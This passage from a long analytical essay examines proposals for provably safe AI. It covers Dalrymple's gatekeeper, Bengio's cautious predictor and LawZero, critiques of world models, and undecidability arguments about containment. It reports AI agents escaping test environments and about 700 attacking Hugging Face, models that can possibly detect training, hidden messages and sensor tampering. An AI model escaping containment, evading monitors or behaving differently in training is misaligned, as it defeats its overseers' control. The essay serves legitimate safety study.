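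Neural networks can also be used in these proofs. For example, the equations for fluid flow are short but extremely hard to solve. If a network proposes a solution, a program can substitute it into the equations and measure the error, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the network.

Dalrymple argues that people could read such a model because the best scientific theories tend to be short, whereas a good engineering design, such as a graphics chip, can have billions of parts. He expects proofs about large systems to be too complicated for anyone to follow, but their scientific assumptions to be just about readable. He thinks auditing those assumptions would take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

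This answers the objection about prediction, but a limit has to be tight enough to be useful, since "at most 100%" is always true. A model that allows for many possibilities produces safe but loose limits, which may leave a verifier unable to approve any controller. The argument from short theories is also much stronger for power grids than for people. Dalrymple's own examples were mostly industrial: supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids. He said there was nothing yet that anyone could try, and expected the first useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

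### Problems with only one right answer

A controller can meet its specification and still contain something its users would not want. Suppose a superintelligent system has to design a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Thousands of designs might qualify, and the system could choose one whose surface carries a hidden message. Dalrymple therefore wanted to give such a system only problems with a single correct answer.

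People would write a ranked list of perhaps 50 criteria for a design. Smoothness of shape might come after cost and efficiency, followed by evenness of curvature. The later criteria only break ties, so they don't need to matter to anyone. The system must then prove that the design it submitted is the single best one by these criteria, which leaves it no choice except whether to answer.

Requiring the unique best controller removes the system's freedom to choose among controllers, but it makes the proof much harder. Many controllers could keep the tank's risk below 1 in 1,000, and a checker can approve any of them by examining that controller alone. To show that one is the unique best, the system must rule out every other possible controller. The system could also still send a small signal by choosing which problems to answer.

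Dalrymple's rough personal guess was that tasks for which people could write such specifications generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. This figure describes what might be possible with enough time to write all the specifications. He called the restriction to these tasks severe compared with what unrestricted AI could do.

The plan also needs a container that a superintelligent system cannot escape. Dalrymple considered this the easy part and thought such a container could hold for 20 or 30 years, though he acknowledged that the highest level of computer security was not yet possible. However, Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that advanced models have already escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

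### Bengio's method for cautious predictions

Yoshua Bengio wants a system to consider many possible world models at once, so that nobody has to choose one and certify it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories that all fit the evidence. One is correct, but nobody knows which. A system that followed the majority could ignore the one theory that correctly predicts a disaster. If the system instead uses the highest risk estimate from any of the theories, that estimate cannot be lower than the true risk.

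Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method uses Bayes's rule to weight each one, multiplying its initial plausibility by the probability, under that theory, of what the system has since observed. It then ranks the theories by weight and keeps only those with at least a share α of the combined weight of themselves and all theories ranked above them. The system refuses an action if the probability of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a threshold.

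For example, suppose that α is 5% and the threshold for harm is also 5%:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Share of weight so far | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 100% | yes |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | 33% | yes |
| C | 9% | 20% | 9% | yes |
| D | 1% | 90% | 1% | no |

The weighted average probability of harm is 2.9%, so a system that used the average would go ahead. The cautious system refuses because the probability is 20% under theory C.

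Let p be the true theory's weight before any observations. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ · p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never drops the true theory. In that case, the highest risk estimate among the theories it keeps is always at least as high as the true risk. As in the water tank example, the proof uses a supermartingale, which here is one divided by the true theory's weight. The chance that this weight ever falls below δ times its initial value is therefore at most δ.

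Nobody knows p, the weight the true theory started with. If it was one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. The system then has to account for very far-fetched theories, some of which will predict harm from almost any action. If the true theory is not on the list, p is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. An agent could play for up to 25 rounds, but any reward above a certain size made the machine explode. This was a simple model of a conflict between profit and safety. There were 1,024 possible theories of the rewards. With a small α, the system rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the system rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With values in between, the system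 performed about as well as one that used the simple average, and sometimes worse. The guarantee therefore took away most of the agent's usefulness, even in a tiny world where the true theory was one of those considered.

A clear advantage of the method is that developers do not have to define harm exactly. The theories can include different interpretations of a rule, and the system avoids actions that any plausible interpretation forbids. The method can also account for sensor tampering. "Harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" fit the same data until somebody interferes with the sensors, so a cautious system keeps both theories. If interference counts as harm under the first theory, the system can avoid even an initial attempt at tampering.

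Dalrymple and colleagues place world models learned this way at level 2, or at level 4 if they pass further checks. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and probabilities, because exact calculation would take far too long. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit them.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

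*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would make predictions but have no goals of its own. People could use it, for example, to help develop more capable AI without relying on AI agents. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's most detailed account of why the system should be safe. The design has four parts.

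1. Software labels the training data according to its source. If a newspaper says that a bridge is safe, the data record that the newspaper said so on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. A *predictor* learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. It considers "the bridge is safe" as one possible explanation of why the newspaper said so.
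3. For harder questions, an *explainer* suggests intermediate statements, and the predictor combines their probabilities.
4. A *guardrail* uses the predictor to compare the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it stays silent. It blocks the answer if the difference is too large.

Training rewards the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, so what happens after somebody uses its answers doesn't affect the reward. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. A chatbot rewarded for users' approval can learn to flatter them, but this predictor's training would not reward it for influencing anyone.

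Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

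These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, since serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that C is small because training does not directly reward such coordinated underestimation. The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the case for safety depends on these two informal arguments. The argument about C is weaker, because a network that pursues hidden goals could emerge from training for reasons unrelated to harm, for instance if it were easier to find. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue that either the network's explanations must reveal it or its errors must form a pattern that training penalises.

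The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. It also does not establish whether the training data contain enough information to recognise a given danger. The labelling software in the first step exists only as a list of requirements.

The third step depends on consistent probabilities. If z stands for the possible intermediate statements, then the direct answer to a question y in context x should match the combined one:

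P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | z, x)

The sum runs over all the possibilities for z. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests leading language models on this rule, notes that earlier studies found such models breaking even simpler rules. For example, a model may rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. LawZero's training method would penalise such inconsistencies, but nobody has yet shown how well this works in a full-sized system.

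LawZero's public description, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claims more than the theorem proves but does state its limits. It says that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but also that the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The first claim goes too far, because a guardrail that withholds risky answers makes a system less useful, as the gambling machine experiment showed.

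By late 2026 LawZero had produced mainly theory. Its website also lists a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a common training technique, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. That would matter for any safety method that assumes a system behaves the same way in training and in use.

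LawZero has grown quickly. It reportedly began with US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year, but had not settled on a product. That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and test the main parts of Scientist AI at scale.

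LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to Be Giant, the first use will be a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high. This would test the predictor's accuracy in practice, but the 2026 theorem would not guarantee the safety of the monitored systems.

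## Whether the world and safety can be described well enough, 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple's gatekeeper and Bengio's guardrail both have to judge what an action will do outside the computer. From 2024, critics of guaranteed safe AI focused on this requirement. They mostly accepted that machines would get good at proofs, but doubted that anyone could describe the world accurately enough for the proofs to matter, define harm precisely, or persuade companies to bear the cost.

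Andrew Dickson wrote the longest critique. Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a shorter one in a talk, though he did not oppose formal methods. He maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use, and had been offered co-authorship of the framework paper.

### Proofs about symbols and proofs about things

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and mathematical rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology, minds or societies. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers had used formal verification to look for internal errors in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cited figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would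 cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

In the discussion below Dickson's essay, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific points and accepted that the rarity of formal methods was some evidence against them. But he expected both attackers and proof-writing tools to become much stronger within a decade. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, cites a forecast that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2027 and superhuman AI a year or two later. That timeline is a reason to want such proofs soon, but it isn't evidence that they are achievable.

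He answered that physics already has complete rules for everyday life. The standard theories of particles and gravity hold at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Another commenter objected that nobody could work out from those theories how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead use separate approximations for fluids, metals and semiconductors, and fit them to measurements. That description is fair, so a world model will nearly always contain approximations whose errors somebody has to estimate.

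Omohundro made a better argument using bridges. Engineers build reliable bridges with approximate rules, he argued, and a proof assistant could check that a design follows every rule, so nobody would have to trust the designer. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and expected to have no trouble designing a bridge that obeyed all the rules and fell down. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand a powerful AI adversary and concluded that engineers needed stricter rules. But to write rules that survive a deliberate search for loopholes, engineers would need a much better model of how bridges fail, and Dickson doubted they could get one.

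The model's level of detail matters too. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro cited this as a failure that provable design could address. One reader objected that nobody can model a ship atom by atom, and that a proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial and worthless because the power supply in the diagram never fails. Omohundro answered that nobody can rule out physical failures, so the aim was to limit their probability and the damage they do.

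Philosophers had made the general objection in the 1980s, before anyone applied it to AI safety. Ammann narrowed it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Like Dalrymple, she wanted a world model to set limits on what could happen, not to forecast it. Such a model has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it does not have to be exact. She mentioned a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they represented it with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how far the springs differ from real rubber. The robot is evidence that a crude model can be useful, but a guarantee requires a sound one.

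Dickson next objected that even with perfect rules, a prediction needs measurements of the starting conditions. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replied that a limit requires far less data than a forecast, and the water tank example supports this. If engineers know only that the water starts no more than 3 centimetres above its normal level, the limit on risk that the certificate guarantees rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128, so the guarantee is weaker but still holds. This answers Dickson's objection for systems that have such a certificate, but nobody has one for a human body. The objection became pressing only after 2013, because earlier proposals sought proofs about a program's decisions, which required few measurements of the world.

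Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine. Ammann proposed cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular device, though people would still have to trust the chip that holds the keys. Omohundro himself described an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until neighbouring cells change their contents. The attack can work even if the chip's logical design is correct. Signatures therefore answer part of Dickson's objection but leave open whether the hardware is sound.

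One of his complaints rested on misreading supporters as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe pointed out that the 2024 framework allows the specification to include a probability of harm. The misreading was understandable, since Tegmark and Omohundro had written in 2023 that even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible".

### How much a wrong model costs

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that the framework had not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Instead of showing directly that an AI system is safe, developers have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why.

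The water tank gives an idea of how much depends on the model. The original model put the chance of a rise in any minute at 1/3, with an overflow at 10 centimetres. If the true probability of a rise is p, and p is below one half, the chance that the tank ever overflows is:

(p / (1 − p))^10

| True probability of a rise | Chance that the tank ever overflows |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 1.7% |
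| 0.45 | 13% |
| 0.49 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 100% |

If the true figure is 1/2, overflow is certain eventually, with a chance of about 20% in the first hour and 79% in the first day. Checking the proof does not reveal this, because the checker compares the certificate with the model, which still uses 1/3.

Ammann's remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. Engineers who know only that the probability is at most 0.40 can use the certificate V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10), which passes the check for every value up to 0.40. The guarantee is then 1.7%, about 18 times weaker but much less sensitive to errors in the assumed probability.

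She also describes a design that doesn't need the probabilities. Suppose a second drain can rescue the tank from any level up to 7. The water rises by at most 1 centimetre a minute, so at level 5 or below the untrusted controller can safely run for two more minutes. Above that, the second drain opens. The checker has to cover only the next two minutes, and its result is the same whether the probability of a rise is 1/3 or 1/2. The guarantee now depends on the second drain and on the limit of 1 centimetre a minute, both of which engineers can test.

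For most systems some doubt about the model will remain. Let b be the proved limit on the probability of harm and q the chance that the model is wrong. If no limit holds when the model is wrong, then all anyone can say is:

P(harm) ≤ (1 − q) · b + q

If the proved limit is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the overall limit is 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. Lowering the proved limit to one in a billion would hardly change this, but halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve it. Observing no failures in 300 realistic trials would also support a limit of one in a hundred, with 95% confidence, but nobody can run 300 trials of a possible catastrophe.

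The risk is at most one in a hundred, and it may be far lower, since a system can be safe even if its model is wrong. A backup that worked in 99% of the cases where the model is wrong would lower that limit to about one in 10,000. This is a strong argument for spending money on backups and audits once the proof is reasonably good.

Nobody knows how to calculate q. Omohundro accepted that a false assumption can undo every guarantee that depends on it. He wanted a precise estimate of how likely each assumption was to be false, but thought the philosophical groundwork for such estimates did not exist yet. Hatfield-Dodds was therefore right that the problem becomes whether the model is accurate, as Smith had argued in 1985 about all software. The replies weaken the objection only for machines whose worst behaviour engineers can limit.

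Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system would be pointless if its developers believed they had a guarantee. That is unfair, because monitoring tests the proof's assumptions, which the proof itself cannot do. But monitoring helps only if it gives a warning before the harm occurs. A monitor can detect rising water at 5 centimetres, before it reaches 10, but a dangerous piece of DNA can leave the laboratory without producing an unusual reading.

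### DNA synthesisers and a mask factory

The sharpest dispute was over machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan required biochemical designs to be "provably safe for humans".

Hatfield-Dodds said this was "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson compared the task with the best existing simulations. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, and chose an unusually simple one to make that possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to show its full effects. DNA can also do harm in more than one way.

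Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. A government body or safety committee would sign the sequences it considered safe, and a synthesiser would refuse to make anything unsigned. If somebody tampered with the machine, it would erase its keys. The proof would show that the machine made only signed sequences, and people would judge whether those sequences were safe. Engineers could plausibly build this, but it differs from the proposal in the 2023 paper, whose wording calls for proofs about safety to humans. It also protects people only as well as the committee judges, and it would delay every experiment that needs a new sequence.

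Ammann also used a biological example but asked an easier question. A virus must enter human cells to infect people. She suggested checking each protein that a virus's genes encode against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. Because the model is cautious, the test would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann said the test was still too hard for current science. It would also miss harmful DNA that does not work by infection, and its reliability would depend on how well software predicts protein behaviour.

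Researchers have used formal methods on a real system, SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders against a database of hazards. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) examines the messages that SecureDNA's computers exchange and reports two design weaknesses. In one part of the system, only one side of a connection had to prove its identity. In another, the design did not tie the database's answers firmly enough to the questions, so an attacker might replay or swap the answers. A later version of the software fixed the first weakness. This work is useful, but it concerns whether the right answer reaches the synthesiser, and what counts as hazardous still depends on the database.

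The mask factory that Dalrymple described in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution requires a model of only one building's machinery and no definition of harmful DNA. Masks also offer some protection against an airborne virus no matter who made it, even if their synthesiser had no safety checks. But the factory does not prevent an attack, and someone still has to distribute the masks in time.

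| What the proof would establish | What the model must cover | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| A DNA design is safe for humans | The human body over many years | What counts as harm |
| A virus cannot enter human cells | Contact between pairs of proteins | Which other dangers to screen for |
| A synthesiser makes only signed sequences | One machine and its security chip | Which sequences to sign |
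| A factory makes only masks | One factory | What counts as a mask |

Critics focused on the first claim, that the world and safety can be described well enough for a formal guarantee, and nobody has successfully defended it. Critics of Friendly AI had raised much the same objection before 2013. The replies succeed only in proving a more limited claim.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Each of these proposals leaves some judgement to people. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to write the specifications, with AI helping to find omissions, and society to agree on the standards. They proposed voting rules, built into secure hardware, for changing them later, but did not settle who would vote. A vaccine company, a defence ministry and a neighbouring country might disagree about which sequences a committee should sign. A proof cannot resolve that disagreement, though it would make the final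 decision unusually hard to evade.

Ammann saw an advantage in written specifications because the public can inspect and argue about them. People often cannot see the instructions that a company gives its chatbot, or tell what effect they have. The benefit is real for a short specification, such as a list of approved sequences, but smaller for one that runs to thousands of lines of mathematics.

Even simple ideas are hard to define. Hatfield-Dodds bet one of the framework's co-authors $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked. He wins if there is no verified design, with at least three copies built, by the end of 2026. If there is one, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Another reader asked what "pick" meant, and whether it would include a robot arm taking the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Someone else said that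 finding a good definition was a large part of the challenge.

Safety is harder to specify for an AI system than for a lock, because an AI system can do harm through other people's machines. One commenter on Dickson's essay, who strongly favoured verified software, gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database somewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug, which makes the database fail. A programmer can prove that the program sends only permitted requests, but proving that it never damages anything else would require a description of every system it might reach, including undiscovered bugs.

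Better proof tools do not remove this difficulty. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark used the word "vericoding" for a process in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI system produces both the program and the proof. This leaves people little to do except decide what to specify, so mistakes in the specification become a larger share of the remaining risk.

Ammann suggested using narrow AI systems to look for those mistakes. Such a system could search for surprising consequences of a specification, or for something that meets the whole specification but that a person would still reject. If the rules for the mask factory covered only size, weight and how many particles get through, the system might return a mask that nobody can breathe through. People would then add a rule about airflow and run the search again. The method is promising because a machine can try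 far more cases than a committee would think of. But like any form of testing, it can reveal gaps in a specification without showing that none are left. Even a perfect proof would therefore rest on a specification that people trust for empirical reasons.

A defender of verification conceded in 1979 that nobody can prove what users want. Work since then has narrowed the problem for products with a clear purpose, but it has made almost no difference for "harm to people" in general.

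### When a tool becomes an agent

Some supporters hoped to avoid the hardest specifications by using AI only as a tool for designing things and proving the designs correct. Hatfield-Dodds thought this arrangement unstable because, once such a tool exists, somebody will turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that ask it, in a loop, for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. The argument goes back to at least 2012, when Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool.

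The gatekeeper is a good answer within its scope. It checks each command before the robot executes it, whether the command came from a person or a loop. If every approved step preserves an invariant, the loop can run for any length of time without breaking it.

People can also run an AI system without a gatekeeper, and a capable system might build or take over equipment that has none. Omohundro admitted that his eventual design requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous. The approach therefore answers the objection only where gatekeepers are in use, so its effectiveness depends on how many people adopt it.

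### Who would accept the cost

Critics had warned before 2013 that developers who stopped to prove things would lose to faster rivals. Hatfield-Dodds added that hand-written or machine-written code would not outperform machine learning at what it does best, so people would always prefer unverified systems for some work, and someone would have to deal with the risks.

Tegmark and Omohundro had argued that turning neural networks into ordinary code need not reduce their performance, because the networks owe their success to how well they learn, not to how they run once trained. This is possible in principle and true of some simple tasks. But in late 2026 the strongest AI systems were still neural networks, so a company that insisted on verified code would have had to give up most of what its customers were paying for.

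Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that survival is worth a great deal. They noted that the world economy produced about $105 trillion a year and asked whether safety was worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion. Even the larger sum could be reasonable for humanity as a whole, but a single company would pay for its own caution and share the benefit with everyone. They therefore wanted the law to require their proof-checking chips, which moves the problem from companies to governments.

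Ammann expected the cost to fall over time because developers can reuse the same world model and specification for many AI systems. Reuse helps a grid operator that replaces its controllers every year, but it helps the first company to adopt the approach less, because that company has to pay for the model.

Her account of where the approach works makes the commercial problem look worse. She recommended it for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and thought it unpromising for chatbots or anything that depends on what particular individuals do. Yet she also wanted it to handle AI systems that could exploit human psychology. A commenter on her reply asked how anyone would build a sound model of psychology, and how much of the valuable work such systems could do if they were limited to verifiable tasks. Dalrymple later guessed that tasks people could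 specify in full made up 5 to 12% of GDP. Hatfield-Dodds's most damaging criticism was that supporters used narrow, well-understood fields to argue that the approach was feasible and general AI to argue that it was important, so their two arguments concerned different systems.

Supporters' partial answer is that narrow uses of formal verification can make general AI less dangerous. Verified software in power stations, water supplies and hospitals would give a hostile AI system fewer ways to attack. That benefit does not require rivals to cooperate, and some operators would want the software anyway.

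The larger hope depended on an agreement among the leading powers. By 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple thought there was no longer any prospect of one, mainly because of China's crash programme to overcome its chip shortage. The old objection about competition has therefore become stronger for general AI, though it is weaker for businesses such as grid operators, which must satisfy a regulator and could gain from a guarantee even if nobody else had one.

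## What undecidability theorems rule out

Most critics of guaranteed safe AI doubted that anyone could describe the world or define harm well enough. An older objection would apply even if the description and the definition were perfect. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some researchers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general AI system.

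### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to determine, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will eventually stop, or *halt*. Suppose some program H always answers this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm solves every case of it.

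In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. It concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is:

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

The proof shows that anyone who had such an algorithm could solve the halting problem. Let q be a program that has the property, and suppose that a program that never produces any output lacks it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w:

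1. Write a new program N that first runs M on w in secret and then behaves exactly like q.
2. If M halts on w, N gives the same outputs as q and has the property. If M runs forever, N never produces any output and lacks the property.
3. Ask the algorithm whether N has the property. Its answer reveals whether M halts on w.

If a program with no output does have the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

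Safety often depends on what a program does while running, as well as on its final output. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies the same construction to rules such as "never leave the sandbox". N simulates M internally and then runs a program known to escape, so N breaks the rule exactly when M halts.

### Proofs about one program at a time

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can check every program for a nontrivial property of its behavior, always give an answer and never be wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that accepts only certain kinds of program, sometimes answers "don't know", or makes mistakes, and advocates of formal guarantees need only the first two of these exceptions.

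Proofs about particular programs are still possible under the theorem. Kang and Kim call the belief that it rules them out "a misreading of what undecidability is about". Similarly, no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, but mathematicians still prove theorems.

Some programs are trivial to prove safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must block any that would open a safe. One kind of program has two instructions, which load a number and return it. Neither instruction opens the safe, so the program never does. A program does not have to halt to be proved safe, as in the lift controller example.

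Another of Pérez-Acle's programs is almost as short but far harder to judge. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when he wrote. Running the program does not help, because there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. A cautious gatekeeper would answer "don't know" and refuse to run it.

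If a program breaks a rule that something must never happen, anyone can confirm this by running it until the violation occurs. Confirming that a program is safe takes a proof, and some safe programs have no such proof in a given set of axioms. Kang and Kim therefore recommend building a system so that a proof of its safety exists before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

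### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in a journal in 2021), is the best-known paper to claim more. It defines a superintelligent machine as *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy must solve the *harming problem*, which is to decide, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm people.

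Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program and, if that program halts, carries out an action that harms people. An algorithm that could always tell whether HaltHarm causes harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. They then assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, and conclude that containing it is impossible.

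The theorem is correct, but the definition of "containable" requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. A gatekeeper that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe does not have to solve the harming problem. It will block some harmless programs too, but it will never let a harmful one through if its model and specification are right.

The assumption about simulation also proves less than it seems to, because an ordinary computer with enough memory can simulate any program too. In DARPA's tests, the attackers could run whatever they liked inside the Linux partition. The guarantee about the seL4 kernel did not depend on predicting what they would run, because it concerned the partition's isolation from the rest of the system.

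Alfonseca and colleagues briefly consider formal verification but dismiss it because, they say, it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligent machine would be written in a fully general programming language and would take in the state of the world. The first reason is weak, since the verified seL4 kernel is written in C, a general language. The second is more serious, but it concerns the difficulty of building a world model, which would remain even if every program were easy to analyse.

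In July 2026, AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment through its package registry, the service that supplied it with software, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved anything about it. Kang and Kim point out that even a valid proof might not have prevented the escape, because it could have relied on the same incomplete description of the registry as the tests. That description covered only fetching software, but the agents could also use the real registry to send requests to other servers.

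### A program that asks about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can have all three qualities in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

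The simplest version of their proof concerns an AI system A that judges whether programs always halt. They write a program that asks A about the program itself. The program loops forever if A answers that it halts, and otherwise halts at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer that the program halts, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this, but A can never give that answer. Retraining A to handle this program does not help, because the same trick works on the retrained system.

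The proof is sound, and it is closely related to the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for agents that reason about their own proofs. A defender of formal guarantees would reject its definition of AGI, because one contrived problem can disqualify a system that solves everything else. The same trick works on people, since a program could ask a particular mathematician whether it will halt and then run forever if she says yes. She would have to decline to answer, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

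The definition of safety is also unusual because it concerns false statements instead of harm. A gatekeeper that declines to judge the troublesome program remains safe and loses one useless program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system might have all three qualities under looser definitions that are still useful in practice. They add that systems with general abilities might one day run into such self-referential questions in ordinary use.

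### Systems that keep changing themselves

The broadest claim concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a general system will stay safe, though he accepts that people can check a fixed, finite system at one moment.

In his definitions, an alignment property P is a set of acceptable functions from inputs to outputs. A *transition operator* Φ is a rule that takes the code of any program x and returns the code of its next version, Φ(x). The theorem concerns the set of programs for which an update makes no difference to safety:

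x has property P if and only if Φ(x) has property P.

He proves that no algorithm can decide which programs belong to this set. Whether an update leaves a program's safety unchanged is itself a non-trivial property of what the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies. The proof requires that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

A defender would reject that condition. Fallenstein and Kumar's self-updating system installs a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. If the proofs are sound, this rule never replaces a safe version with an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting self-modification in this way avoids the result, but argues that it sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

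He also concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, which he calls a narrow system. This does not follow from the theorem, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose that version n of a program answers 1 to every request numbered up to n and 0 to all others, and that each update replaces version n with version n + 1. No two versions compute the same function, so the system never stops changing what it computes. But induction proves that every version answers every request with 0 or 1. The update rule may still ruin other programs, as the theorem requires. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not rule out a proof about one particular series of versions.

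Gumbau Mezquita's argument about supervision has a similar gap. He reasons that only another general AI system could fully examine a general AI system, so the supervisor would need a supervisor, and so on without end. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out what the system will do, but not of a fixed proof checker, because the system being checked has to supply the proof.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, also argue from the halting problem that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable". They suggest letting AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. In ten debates on ethical questions, they found that contrarian agents widened the range of opinions among openly available models. This is weak support for the proposal, because a wider range of opinions in a debate does not show that rival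 agents would prevent harm.

### Systems that always halt

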